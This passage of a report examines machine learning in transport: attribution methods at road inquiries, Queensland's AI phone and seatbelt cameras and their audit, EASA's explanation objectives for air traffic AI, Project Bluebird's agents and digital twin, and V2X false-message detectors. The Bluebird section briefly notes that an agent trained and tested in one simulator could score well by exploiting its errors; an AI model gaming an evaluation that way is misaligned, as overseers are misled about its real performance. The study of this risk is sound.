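### What an inquiry asks and what attributions supply

In England, a disputed road scheme can go to a public inquiry, where an inspector hears the promoter and the objectors. Objectors can challenge the traffic forecast, and the promoter has to defend the forecast's assumptions, validation and sensitivity tests, which rerun the model with different inputs. For a learned model, a supplier might instead offer an attribution method, which assigns each input a share of one output. Methods based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory, calculate how much the output changes when an input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

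Suppose a model forecasts 1,200 vehicles an hour against a baseline of 1,000. An attribution might split the extra 200 into +150 for population growth, +80 for rising car ownership and −30 for fuel prices.

| Question at the inquiry | What usually answers it | What an attribution adds |
|---|---|---|
| What did you assume about population, jobs and fuel prices? | A list of inputs and their sources | How much each input moved this forecast, but not whether it is realistic |
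| What if the population grows more slowly? | A rerun with lower growth | Very little, since it describes only the run already made |
| Does the model match real traffic? | Comparison with independent counts and journey times | Nothing |
| Why would traffic rise on my street? | The trips and routes behind the increase | Possibly a useful summary, if it is faithful to the model |

A sensitivity test does not require seeing inside the model, so it is as easy to run on a learned model as on a conventional one. But the results may not be meaningful when the new inputs lie outside the learned model's training data. Learned models could still be useful as fast imitations of detailed simulations. Saroj and Myers note that a detailed simulation needs a full run for every scenario, whereas a trained imitation could screen hundreds, and planners could then rerun the decisive ones on the original simulation.

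An attribution is faithful if the inputs it ranks highly are the ones the model relies on. Adebayo et al. (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones. An explanation of what a model has learned should then change completely, but two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same pictures. Hooker et al. (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deleted the pixels that each method ranked as most important and retrained the classifier. For several popular methods, accuracy fell no more than when they deleted pixels at random.

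Both studies used images, so they don't settle how well attributions work on traffic data. They do show that an explanation's plausibility is not evidence that it is faithful, and the same tests would work on a forecast. If an attribution credits a sensor, an engineer can remove that sensor's data, retrain the model, and check whether accuracy falls more than it does after removing a random sensor's data. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test by removing the accident records. Their test is better evidence that the model uses those records than the maps of its attention weights that they also present.

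### Guidance on machine learning in forecasting

DfT's validation standards for highway models do not mention machine learning. They apply to a model's outputs, so a promoter could use them for a learned model, but they contain no rules on keeping test data out of training or on forecasting beyond the range of the training data. DfT's index page, *Transport analysis guidance*, describes a separate forecasting unit that covers the use of official demand projections and acknowledges that forecasts are inherently uncertain.

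The National Academies' *Implementing Machine Learning at State Departments of Transportation* (2024) is a US guide to adopting machine learning, not a standard for forecasts. It takes agencies through a pilot project, with two points at which they decide whether to continue, and tells them to monitor a deployed model for drift in its data or performance. Delaware already uses deep learning to predict traffic flow, and Louisiana is replacing traditional estimates of traffic volume with estimates from learned models.

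One of the guide's reasons not to use machine learning is that an agency may need an interpretable model to know why an input produced a given outcome. The guide names trip estimation and traffic assignment among the planning problems that researchers have tackled with machine learning, but a forecast for a contested road clearly needs that explanation. By the guide's criteria, a state would have good grounds to keep a conventional model for the inquiry and use learned models in the control room.

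## Phone and seatbelt cameras in Queensland

A driver accused of holding a phone can test the evidence more directly than objectors at an inquiry can test a traffic forecast, because there is a photograph, whereas the forecast traffic hasn't happened yet. In Queensland, Australia, machine learning picks out these photographs. According to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads, a driver now pays 1,295 Australian dollars for a phone offence and the same for each occupant without a seatbelt. Each offence also adds four demerit points, which count towards losing a licence.

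### From the roadside to the notice

iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that the department first used the cameras, developed by Acusensus, in July 2021. Some are fixed above the road and run all the time, and others move between sites. Each takes several images of every passing vehicle, showing the number plate and the front seats. Image-recognition software checks the images for drivers using a phone and front-seat occupants wearing a seatbelt wrongly or not at all.

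If the software detects no offence, it deletes the images. If it detects a possible offence, it hides irrelevant details to protect people's identities, then sends the picture to an employee of the private contractor that owns and runs the cameras. The employee either discards the picture or refers it to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two officers decide whether to issue a fine. The Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras* page describes the image as going straight from the AI to the Revenue Office, so many drivers probably don't know that the contractor's staff look at it first.

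The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024.

| Stage | Number | Share passed to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Flags checked by the contractor | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Possible offences checked by the Revenue Office | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | |

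An assessment is not the same as a car, because the software can assess one photograph for both phones and seatbelts.

The notice goes to the vehicle's registered operator, who can name someone else as the driver. The recipient can pay the fine, dispute it by sending an enquiry to the Revenue Office, or go to court. If they do nothing, the state typically refers the fine to its debt registry after 28 days.

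### Why people check the flags

Suppose that 1 driver in 400 is committing an offence, and that a detector catches 95% of offenders but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Of 40,000 drivers, 100 are offending, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 399 of the 39,900 who have done nothing wrong. The share of flagged drivers who are guilty is

95 / (95 + 399) ≈ 19%

This detector classifies 99% of drivers correctly, but the offence is so rare that if the state fined everyone the detector flagged, four in five fines would go to innocent people. If 1 driver in 10 were committing it, 91% of the people flagged would be offenders.

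If a reviewer then confirms all 95 offenders and wrongly confirms one innocent driver in 50, about 8 innocent drivers will receive fines, or 8% of all fines issued. A second reviewer with the same error rate would cut that share to well under 1%, but only if the two make their mistakes independently. Queensland's two officers look at the same photograph, so glare that misleads one may well mislead the other.

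About 4% of the AI's flags in 2024 led to a fine, far below the 19% in the example, partly because the contractor deliberately checks a large number of flags while the AI's accuracy improves. A sensitive filter misses fewer offenders, which matters because people without a seatbelt are about nine times more likely to die in a crash. But it also leaves the contractor's staff with about 7,400 pictures a day to check, very few of which lead to a fine.

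Even a very low rate of human error matters at this scale. About 2.6 million flags led to no fine. If people had let through one more false flag for every thousand they stopped, about 2,600 more drivers would have been wrongly fined.

### What the audit found

The stage-by-stage numbers measure only how many images each stage passed on, although the audit office presents them as an insight into the programme's accuracy. Reviewers who approved images at random could produce the same totals. Measuring accuracy requires a sample of images whose correct answers are known, including images that the AI would have discarded. National Highways did something similar in England when it compared its radar alerts with camera footage.

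The department may already hold some of this evidence. Its contract sets performance indicators for the AI, it meets the contractor every quarter, and it checks weekly whether the AI's results agree with human assessments. The audit office publishes no results from these checks. In February 2025 the state MP Michael Berkman asked for the system's rates of false positives and false negatives and for the share of fines that drivers contested successfully. The minister's answer, in the Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), contains no figures. Berkman also asked what rules officers use to decide whether an offence has occurred, and the minister referred that question to the Treasurer, who oversees the Revenue Office.

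The main gap the auditors found was that the department had not done a full ethical risk assessment, which state policy has required since September 2024. The department had assessed the cameras before then, mostly through privacy reviews that also touched on discrimination and accountability. It had not checked whether its oversight of the cameras met the new policy, and it had no central list of the AI systems it used. The auditors' criticism of missing monitoring was about QChat, a chatbot for government staff that they examined in the same audit.

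The auditors' view of the cameras' governance is unclear. The written report describes it as "well positioned" to oversee ethical risks. A month later, at a hearing recorded in the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), Auditor-General Rachel Vagg told MPs that the department had not established adequate governance for the system.

At the same hearing, an audit director, Tony Guerrero, said that the results of the weekly audits are used to train the model. This should improve its filtering, but the model may also learn the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers regularly mistake a sunlit belt for a missing one, training on their decisions would lead the model to flag more sunlit belts.

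The department accepted the recommendations in September 2025. In its reply, which the Queensland Audit Office published, the department promised an ethical risk assessment of the cameras by 31 December 2025, but the timetable beside that promise gives the second quarter of 2026. No assessment appears to have been published. In April 2026, the Queensland Parliament's page for its inquiry, *Consideration of Auditor-General Report 2*, listed one hearing and no committee report.

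### The photograph as an explanation

A driver who receives a fine sees the evidence but isn't told why the software flagged the picture. That is probably enough for most fines, because the software decides only which pictures people look at. The offence is using the phone, and a magistrate can judge that from the photograph whether or not the model had a good reason to flag it. A map of the pixels that most influenced the model would not help the magistrate, even if it were faithful to the model. The EU AI Act's right to an explanation, where it applies, probably doesn't require such a map.

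The photograph also lets drivers find mistakes. CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* describes a Queensland driver whose notice accused him of having a phone on his lap, although both images on the notice showed the phone in a windscreen mount. In a similar Dutch case, according to press reports from early 2024, Tim Hansen received a €380 fine for using a phone when the picture showed him scratching his head with an empty hand. Dutch procedure also requires a person to confirm each flag. In both cases the reviewers approved a picture that did not show the offence, and the driver noticed the mistake from the same picture.

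### Where the photograph is not enough

Some camera images are too unclear to show whether a driver committed an offence. *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny* (McArthur, 2026) reports the case of Milly Bartlett, a driver in Western Australia, which has a similar camera system. Bartlett says she was wearing her belt, but strong sunlight turned it white in the black-and-white image and it blended into her top. She faced a $550 fine and eight demerit points, and had received no answer three weeks after appealing. *'Unreliable': AI Road Camera Case Thrown Out by Aussie Court* (Drive, May 2026) reported that an Australian court had dismissed a camera fine because the image was unreliable.

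An ambiguous picture does not explain the fine, because the driver needs to know why the reviewers resolved the doubt against them. The Revenue Office could require officers to explain their decision in a sentence, or to drop any case where the belt can't be seen clearly. Dropping unclear cases would let some offenders off, but that would be appropriate for a fine this large.

A fine can also be wrong when the picture is accurate. Between January 2024 and February 2026 Queensland issued over 78,000 camera fines for seatbelts, and more than 52,000 of them concerned passengers, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Impact Analysis Statement* (2026). The driver receives the fine because the cameras cannot identify a passenger. Hugo Burton, a 22-year-old software engineer, was fined after his passenger moved the sash of the seatbelt under the passenger's own arm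 on a Brisbane motorway. He represented himself in court in January 2026 and won. The magistrate, Kerry Magee, found that prosecutors had not ruled out that Burton honestly and reasonably believed his passenger's belt was on properly.

The AI and the reviewers all read Burton's picture correctly, so a more accurate model would have led to the same fine. The case depended on what he could reasonably have known, which cameras don't record. In June 2026 the department proposed letting drivers name a passenger aged 16 or over, who would be fined instead, with no demerit points for either of them. This would address the most common complaint, but a driver whose 15-year-old passenger slips out of a seatbelt would still be liable.

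Medical exemptions raise a similar difficulty. James Lister, the MP who chaired the hearing on the audit, described constituents who kept a doctor's letter in the glove box. Police who stopped them had accepted it, in one case for 38 years. After the cameras arrived, these constituents received fines and learned that they had to complete a new form. The state asks people with an exemption to notify the department, according to *The Penalties* on its StreetSmarts road-safety site. An officer at the roadside could hear the explanation before deciding on a fine, but with cameras people have to give it in advance or on appeal. Lister asked whether adopting AI should prompt an agency to review the procedures around it. An ethical risk assessment before the cameras started might have caught this problem, since the police practice was already decades old.

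### Drivers who never contest

Appeals correct only the wrongful fines that drivers contest. Pearls and Irritations' *Queensland’s seatbelt fines deserve a Robodebt warning*, an opinion piece, says the notice does not fully explain how to get a review and in effect tells people to pay or go to court. It also describes prosecutors dropping cases at the last minute, which left the drivers unable to recover their costs. Avinash Singh, a lawyer interviewed by McArthur, says the authorities turn down many legitimate requests for review and that drivers have to go to court to get a fair hearing. Going to court may cost more than the fine. According to Guessing Headlights' *Woman Wins Year-Long Court Battle Fighting Unfair Seatbelt Ticket*, a motoring site's account of a television report, contesting a fine of about $1,200 cost one Australian family more than $6,000.

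Western Australia has published more about its withdrawn fines. In the first six months, it issued more than 53,000 seatbelt notices and withdrew about 2,000, and most appeals succeeded, according to *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026), a political statement critical of the state's government. WhichCar reports that about 5,700 fines, or 7%, were overturned, apparently over a longer period. The state's police commissioner, Col Blanch, said prosecutors drop cases where the driver has a reasonable defence and they see no reasonable prospect of conviction.

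The 7% is not the AI's error rate, because many of these drivers had a passenger or child who had moved the belt, so the software read the picture correctly. It also doesn't measure how many fines were unjust, because it leaves out drivers who had an equally good defence but paid. If drivers had a good defence to 10% of fines and half of them appealed successfully, the state would withdraw only 5%. *AI Camera Fines Dropped* raises the case of drivers who paid and then saw the state withdraw identical fines from others.

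Critics compare the cameras to Robodebt, a federal scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments that people often did not owe. On 30 November 2026, the day before four fixed cameras in Western Australia were due to start issuing fines, the Seatbelt Advocacy Group called the technology "robo-debt on wheels" (6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’: AI traffic cameras branded ‘cruel’ by advocacy group* (2026)). The comparison is a bit unfair, since a camera fine comes with a photograph and, in Queensland, at least two people have approved it, but it is fair in that both systems rely on the person accused to find the error.

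Queensland could estimate the number of wrongful fines without waiting for appeals. Each month it could draw a random sample of paid fines and have people outside the Revenue Office review the pictures without knowing the earlier decisions. A sample of 1,000 would measure an error rate of around 2% to within about one percentage point. The review would miss defences the pictures don't show, so the state would also need to ask some of the sampled drivers what happened. If a whole category of fines turned out to be unsound, the state could refund everyone in it, including those who had paid without complaint.

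## Explanation requirements in air traffic control

An air traffic controller may have only seconds to accept or reject a turn recommended by software, whereas Queensland drivers have weeks to study the photograph behind a fine. Controllers keep aircraft apart by issuing clearances, which are instructions to pilots about height, heading or speed. In the airspace between airports, any two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what explanations AI should provide in work like this.

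### Levels of authority

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they decide and do without a person.

| Level | Who decides and acts | EASA's example | Explanation the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with better information | Software that analyses climb profiles to spot conflicts | None beyond existing design rules |
| 1B | The person, with suggestions | A suggested landing sequence | Enough to support the decision |
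| 2A | The system does a fixed share of the work, and the person can override it | Finding and resolving conflicts between aircraft | Feedback on what it decided or did |
| 2B | Both, dividing the work as they go | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss alternatives |
| 3A | The system, with a person who steps in only when needed | One person managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
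| 3B | The system alone | Fully autonomous control of a block of airspace | None, because there is no user |

The Interstate 24 speed-limit controller would probably count as Level 3A. Engineers, regulators and investigators need explanations at every level, including 3B.

EASA will not at first accept machine learning components at the two most demanding software assurance levels for air traffic management. Some of its objectives at those levels do not yet have an accepted means of compliance.

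### Learning assurance

Because engineers can't check a trained model against written requirements line by line, EASA adds a process called learning assurance. Engineers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen and in all foreseeable conditions.

Software engineers often draw development as a V, working down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA's version is a W, because engineers test a learned model after training it and again after building it into the operational software. They must also show that the training data cover the conditions of use. One method EASA suggests is to divide those conditions into many small boxes, for example by height and speed, and check that each contains enough examples. For the queue sign described earlier, the box for thick fog would have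 held only six queues.

### Explanations for developers and investigators

EASA names four groups who need explanations: developers, certifiers, investigators and users. This list nearly matches the four audiences for the queue sign, but it leaves out affected people, who in aviation are mostly passengers.

Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 mainly serve developers, certifiers and investigators. The system should indicate the degree of confidence in its output (EXP-04) and monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for (EXP-05). Under EXP-09, the applicant must provide a way to record the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with its user. Recording should start automatically and continue while the system runs.

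An investigator should be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and tell when cooperation between the person and the software broke down. This may require recording the controller's voice or images of the workstation. A road authority that logged only its model's inputs and outputs could not tell whether an operator had seen a bad recommendation and misunderstood it.

### Explanations for controllers

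The objectives for users cover relevance, level of detail and timing. Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the person receiving it can use it to "assess the appropriateness of the decision / action". EASA suggests including the system's goal, the factors it weighed, any trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. If software proposes turning an aircraft left, a relevant explanation might be that the aircraft would otherwise catch up with a slower one ahead.

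EASA's EXP-13 makes the level of detail depend on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. Short explanations suit urgent moments, and longer ones suit quiet periods and new staff. The trust criterion is questionable. EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept less detail, but users who trust it too much have the greatest need for a prompt to check its output.

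EXP-15 requires the applicant to decide when explanations appear, and EXP-16 lets users ask for more. EASA wants users to have the information before an action that will affect how people run the operation. For example, pilots should know before a system lowers the landing gear. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, so the user gets it afterwards. During the situation, the user must rely on what training has taught them about the system, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

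EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that explanations are valid. EASA suggests ways of demonstrating their relevance, detail and timing, but not their validity. This is a serious omission because, as the tests on image classifiers showed, a plausible explanation can have little to do with what a model learned.

These objectives would be largely new for control rooms. European certification rules already cover how flight decks should prevent and manage human error, but EASA found no equivalent requirement for the design of air traffic control equipment.

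### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA can refer to it when assessing a particular product. On 10 November 2025 the agency published a proposed rule, NPA 2025-07. EASA's summary describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems through aviation's separate route. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that it is the first part of a two-stage proposal and that the consultation lasted three months.

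The 2024 paper covers only Levels 1 and 2 and leaves out reinforcement learning. On 3 June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue that adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and Level 3, and accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that September, EASA (2026) still presented both the rule and the third issue as proposals. The agency's current phase of AI rulemaking runs until 2027 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). The 2024 objectives therefore still appear to be guidance, two and a half years after publication.

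### An assurance case for a simulated airspace

The UK's Project Bluebird has already used EASA's guidance to structure an assurance case, although the country has its own aviation regulator. The project is a partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It has built a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real system that uses data from that system, to train and test AI agents that control traffic. The twin covers airspace between 19,500 and 66,000 feet controlled from the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights.

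The main claim in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) is that the twin has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses. Accuracy is how closely the twin matches real data, and fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace. The argument is not a safety case, because no real aircraft depends on the twin. Eleven sub-claims support the main claim, in four groups that each build on the one before.

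| Group | Sub-claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The records are representative, complete and correct | Source systems sometimes log "descend when ready" as "descend now", so the team uses radar to check when the aircraft started down |
| Virtual airspace | The twin represents and replays real traffic accurately and generates realistic new traffic | After feedback on its errors, GPT-5 met every specification for scenarios without conflicts |
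| Flight prediction | Simulated flights match real ones, including how much they vary | Predictions must be more accurate than those of the industry's standard model |
| AI agents | The connection to the twin is reliable, and people can assess the agents' performance and plans | Agents must always keep aircraft separated, and otherwise match experienced controllers |

The evidence on flight prediction is the most detailed. The industry's standard model always gives the same descent for a given type of aircraft from a given height. Real descents vary, partly because controllers don't know an aircraft's weight or how quickly its pilots will respond. The twin keeps the physics of the standard model but learns corrections from data. In a descent, it calculates the drag at height *h* as

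*D*(*h*) = *μ*(*h*) + Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ(*h*)

where *μ*(*h*) is the average drag at that height and the curves *φ*ᵢ(*h*) describe the main ways in which flights differ from the average. The software draws the weights *α*ᵢ at random for each simulated flight, from a distribution fitted to real flights. Repeating this many times produces a realistic spread of descents instead of a single one.

For the Boeing 737-800, Keane and colleagues compared simulated descents with real ones held out of training. When both sets are ranked from quickest to slowest and paired in order, the descent times differ by about 32 seconds on average. At a typical 2,000 feet a minute, an aircraft descends about 1,000 feet in that time, which is the full vertical separation minimum. This average compares groups of flights, so it does not mean that each prediction is wrong by that much.

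The team has set no pass mark for this comparison. For now, the team checks whether the two distributions look similar and whether each version of the model improves on the last. Without a pass mark, the evidence can't yet support the main claim that the twin is "sufficient". The training data also come from July to September 2019, so they are weak evidence for winter flights or for how airlines fly now.

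Keane and colleagues acknowledge most of their digital twin's limitations. They say their assurance case sets out the evidence they still have to produce, and they do not claim that the twin is assured. The case leaves out safety, security and ethics. The twin can't yet simulate holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at a given speed or faster as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed.

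They also doubt whether anyone can assure the twin separately from the agents that train in it. An agent trained and tested in the same simulator could score well by exploiting the simulator's errors. The Interstate 24 controller likewise scored better when measured with its own radar than with independent cameras.

### Controllers watching AI agents

Project Bluebird has put its agents through a modified version of the basic course for trainee controllers, with human controllers as assessors. Keane and colleagues leave the results to a separate paper. The project has also obtained a live data feed and, as of January 2026, aimed to run a live shadow trial, in which an agent would handle a copy of live traffic without directing any aircraft.

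In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two agents direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. The first, Hawk, follows rules and plans only one clearance at a time. The second, Falcon, optimises the routes of several aircraft together. For each aircraft, the display circled the others that had influenced the agent's decision, and for Falcon it also drew the planned routes.

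The display helped the controllers find faults in the agents. Hawk circled one aircraft because a faster one behind was catching up, but the difference was only 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". Hawk also kept directing another flight long after a competent controller would have let it resume its own route, and the controllers could not work out why. They valued seeing Falcon's complete plans but found them harder to interpret. They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and one described growing more negative each time an agent repeated a mistake.

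Hawk and Falcon are not learned models. Hawk circles the aircraft that its rules identify as a risk, and Falcon circles those it includes in its calculation, so both explanations are accurate by design. Project Bluebird also has an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which has no such list of aircraft to display. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, 2026) describes a prototype that adds an explanation layer to a learned model, but leaves testing in more realistic traffic to future work.

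Keane and colleagues propose to meet EASA's validity objective by having experts assess the agents' plans. Experts can judge whether the circled aircraft are the ones they would have worried about, but not whether those aircraft influenced a learned agent. The team could test this better with the twin by removing a circled aircraft from the simulation, running it again and checking whether the agent still issues the same clearance.

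### Better decisions or only more trust

Suppose a controller reviews 100 proposed clearances, 10 of them unsafe. Without explanations, she accepts 84, including 4 unsafe ones. With one display she accepts 96, including 8 unsafe ones, and with another she accepts 89, including 1 unsafe one. Both displays increase the number of proposals she accepts, but the first doubles the number of unsafe ones she accepts. An experiment that measured only acceptance or trust would rank the first display higher.

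The Bluebird sessions can't show whether explanations improve decisions, because the controllers watched and commented but made no decisions, and Procter and colleagues report no comparison with controllers who had no explanations. Seeing the agents' reasoning sometimes gave controllers grounds to trust the agents less, so explanations need not simply increase trust. A controlled experiment would give controllers the same traffic with and without the display, include some deliberately bad proposals, and count separately the good and bad proposals they accepted.

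Controllers rely on more than explanations. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers. The controllers learned from experience and from colleagues where each tool tends to go wrong, and they compared tools when in doubt. They are trained never to rely on tools alone.

That habit of checking depends on skill, which controllers could lose if they only supervised an agent. A controller who is out of practice may understand an agent's explanation and still not notice that the plan is bad. UK controllers must already control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to remain qualified for their airspace. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles so that supervisors keep controlling traffic themselves.

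## Connected vehicles and the detection of false messages

A car that receives a radio warning from an unknown vehicle needs an automatic way to judge whether to trust it, often within a fraction of a second. Air traffic controllers, by comparison, learn over years which of their tools to doubt.

Connected vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading up to ten times a second so that nearby cars can predict their movements. This broadcast is called a cooperative awareness message in Europe and a basic safety message in the US. Separate messages warn of events such as traffic jams or bad weather. Road authorities also install roadside units, which are fixed radios that broadcast information such as the timing of traffic signals. Engineers call the whole exchange V2X, short for "vehicle-to-everything".

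*Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), a white paper from the industry association 5GAA, gives examples of the harm false messages can cause. A wrong position can set off a false alert in another car, and an ordinary car can pose as an emergency vehicle to get a green light.

### What a certificate proves

A certification authority enrols each device and issues it digital certificates. The device signs every message with a secret key, and receivers use the certificate to check the signature. A valid signature shows that an enrolled device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way.

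A valid signature does not show that a message is true, as Kamel, Wolf and colleagues point out in *VeReMi Extension* (2020). A car with a faulty satellite receiver still puts valid signatures on the wrong positions it sends. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, therefore defines misbehaviour as sending false or misleading information, whether on purpose or not.

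To protect drivers' privacy, the system gives cars short-term certificates that make them harder to track and don't reveal their long-term identity. This also makes it harder to deal with a car that sends false messages.

### Plausibility checks

Suppose a car reports a speed of 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and, a tenth of a second later, a position 80 metres further on. At that speed it should have moved 2.5 metres. Covering 80 metres would take a speed of 2,880 km/h, so at least one of the reported values is wrong. A simple rule flags the message when

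|*d* − *vt*| > *e*

where *d* is the distance between the two reported positions, *v* is the reported speed, *t* is the time between the messages and *e* is an allowance for measurement error.

ETSI sorts such checks into five classes, each with its own minimum evidence.

| Class | What the check compares the message with | Example of a failure | Evidence the report must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
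| 1 | Physical limits | A speed too high for that type of vehicle | The message |
| 2 | Earlier messages of the same type from the same sender | The 80-metre jump | At least two messages |
| 3 | The receiving car's map and local knowledge | Open-road speed where the map shows a building | The message, and possibly the map data |
| 4 | The receiving car's own sensors | Radar puts the sender somewhere else | The message, and possibly the sensor readings |
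| 5 | Messages from other vehicles, or of other types | Two cars claim the same spot | At least two messages |

The jump check misses a car that reports every position 50 metres too far to the left, because the changes in its reported position still agree with its speed. Only a comparison with a map, a sensor or another vehicle would catch the error.

Cars can also fail these checks without any attack. A satellite receiver's position can jump when it regains its signal after a tunnel, and an old map may show a field where there is now a road. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), a single failed check is probably not misbehaviour, and detection means finding a pattern of failures over time. This approach suits position messages, which arrive constantly, but a warning of a hazard just ahead is harder to check because the receiving car has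 to react before any pattern can form.

### Learned detectors and their scores

A learned detector replaces or supplements the separate rules with a model trained on labelled examples of true and false messages. Researchers mostly take these examples from VeReMi, a family of simulated datasets in which some vehicles send false data.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) presents a detector that uses a window of recent messages and its own recent decisions to label a sender's behaviour as genuine or not. Sedar and Kalalas trained it by reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty for missing a false message than for flagging an honest one. This priority is sensible for safety, but it means the training tolerates some false accusations.

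They compared it with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Their main score is F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flags that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of false messages caught) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A perfect score is 1. They then deleted 20% of the data at random to imitate faulty sensors and poor radio reception.

| Type of false message | Reinforcement learning, full data | Reinforcement learning, 20% missing | XGBoost, full data | XGBoost, 20% missing |
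|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position repeated | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Position shifted by a fixed amount | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Correct data sent late | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Sedar and Kalalas conclude that their detector consistently beats XGBoost when data are missing, but XGBoost scores slightly higher in two of these five rows. For the repeated position, one sentence of the paper gives the reduced score as 0.88, while the table and a later passage give 0.58. Scores fell much less when the gaps followed a pattern, and the score for the repeated position then stayed above 0.9. Real gaps probably resemble neither version exactly, since all the contents of a radio message are missing when it is lost.

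Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem. When a simulated attacker exploited the gaps in the data, most attacks got past the reinforcement-learning detector, even though its overall accuracy stayed around 90%. XGBoost was much harder to fool. An authority choosing between the two by their scores on the full data would have picked the reinforcement-learning detector, which is easier to evade.

The simulated datasets also contain far more false messages than a real road is likely to, and when false messages are rare, most flags are wrong, as with phone cameras. In the version Sedar and Kalalas used, 30% of vehicles misbehave. A detector with 98% precision and recall when 30% of messages are false would be wrong in about nine of every ten flags on a road where one message in 1,000 is false. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, who introduced the dataset in *VeReMi* (2018), warned that its share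 of attackers does not generalise and advised against using it as the only basis for evaluating a learned detector.

### Unfamiliar attacks and real roads

A detector trained on labelled attacks learns the patterns of those attacks, so it may miss kinds that are not in the training data. Boualouache and Engel report in *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems* (2022) that the original VeReMi dataset contains only attacks on the integrity of messages, such as false positions. The 2020 version adds attacks on availability, such as flooding the channel, but neither version covers attacks on authentication or confidentiality.

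A detector can instead learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever departs from it, which in principle covers attacks nobody has thought of. *VehiGAN*, a detector of this kind, did better than competing detectors on 20 of 35 simulated misbehaviours and about as well on the others. Such a detector can also flag honest people who drive unusually.

*VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest dataset, which simulates traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt with cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, realistic sensor errors and 15 types of attack. Hermann, Remmers and colleagues found these attacks harder to detect than those in the 2020 version. The training and test data come from separate parts of the city, so the standard split measures how well a detector works in an unfamiliar place. Both sets contain all 15 types of attack, however, so it does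 not measure how well a detector handles a type it has not seen. A road authority could test this by leaving one type out of training at a time. The rush-hour tests also cover only five minutes of traffic for each type of road.

Hermann and colleagues add the false data to messages that have already been recorded, so no simulated car ever brakes in response. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) addresses this by studying how the receiving vehicles move, as well as whether a detector notices the attack. Vehicle reactions matter for an assurance case because a missed false message that makes no car react is far less serious than one that causes an emergency stop.

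There seems to be no published figure for how much accuracy these detectors lose on real roads. *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) describes the closest thing to field evidence, a demonstration by the French research institute IRT SystemX with Renault's electric-car company Ampere and others. A demonstration shows that the software can run in a car, but measuring how often it wrongly flags honest drivers would take long-term records from many cars.

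*On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems* examined detectors for attacks on the network inside a car. Inspection of readable decision trees trained on common datasets showed that they often relied on quirks of the data. The results are preliminary, but they give a reason to expect V2X detectors to perform worse outside the datasets they were trained on, and the same inspection would be easy to carry out on them.

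### What a report must contain

When a car's software flags a message as suspicious, it can send a report to a misbehaviour authority, the body that investigates these reports and decides on a response. ETSI lets each manufacturer choose which incidents its cars report. The car uploads the report when it has a connection, perhaps at a charging station or over the owner's Wi-Fi, and doesn't wait for a decision. 5GAA says a full cycle of detection and response can take a week, so receiving cars have to protect themselves in the meantime.

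A report of false messages must identify the sender and the reporter by their short-term certificates, name the checks that failed, and include the original signed messages, so that the authority can verify the accusation for itself. The reporter can't invent the messages, because they carry the sender's signature.

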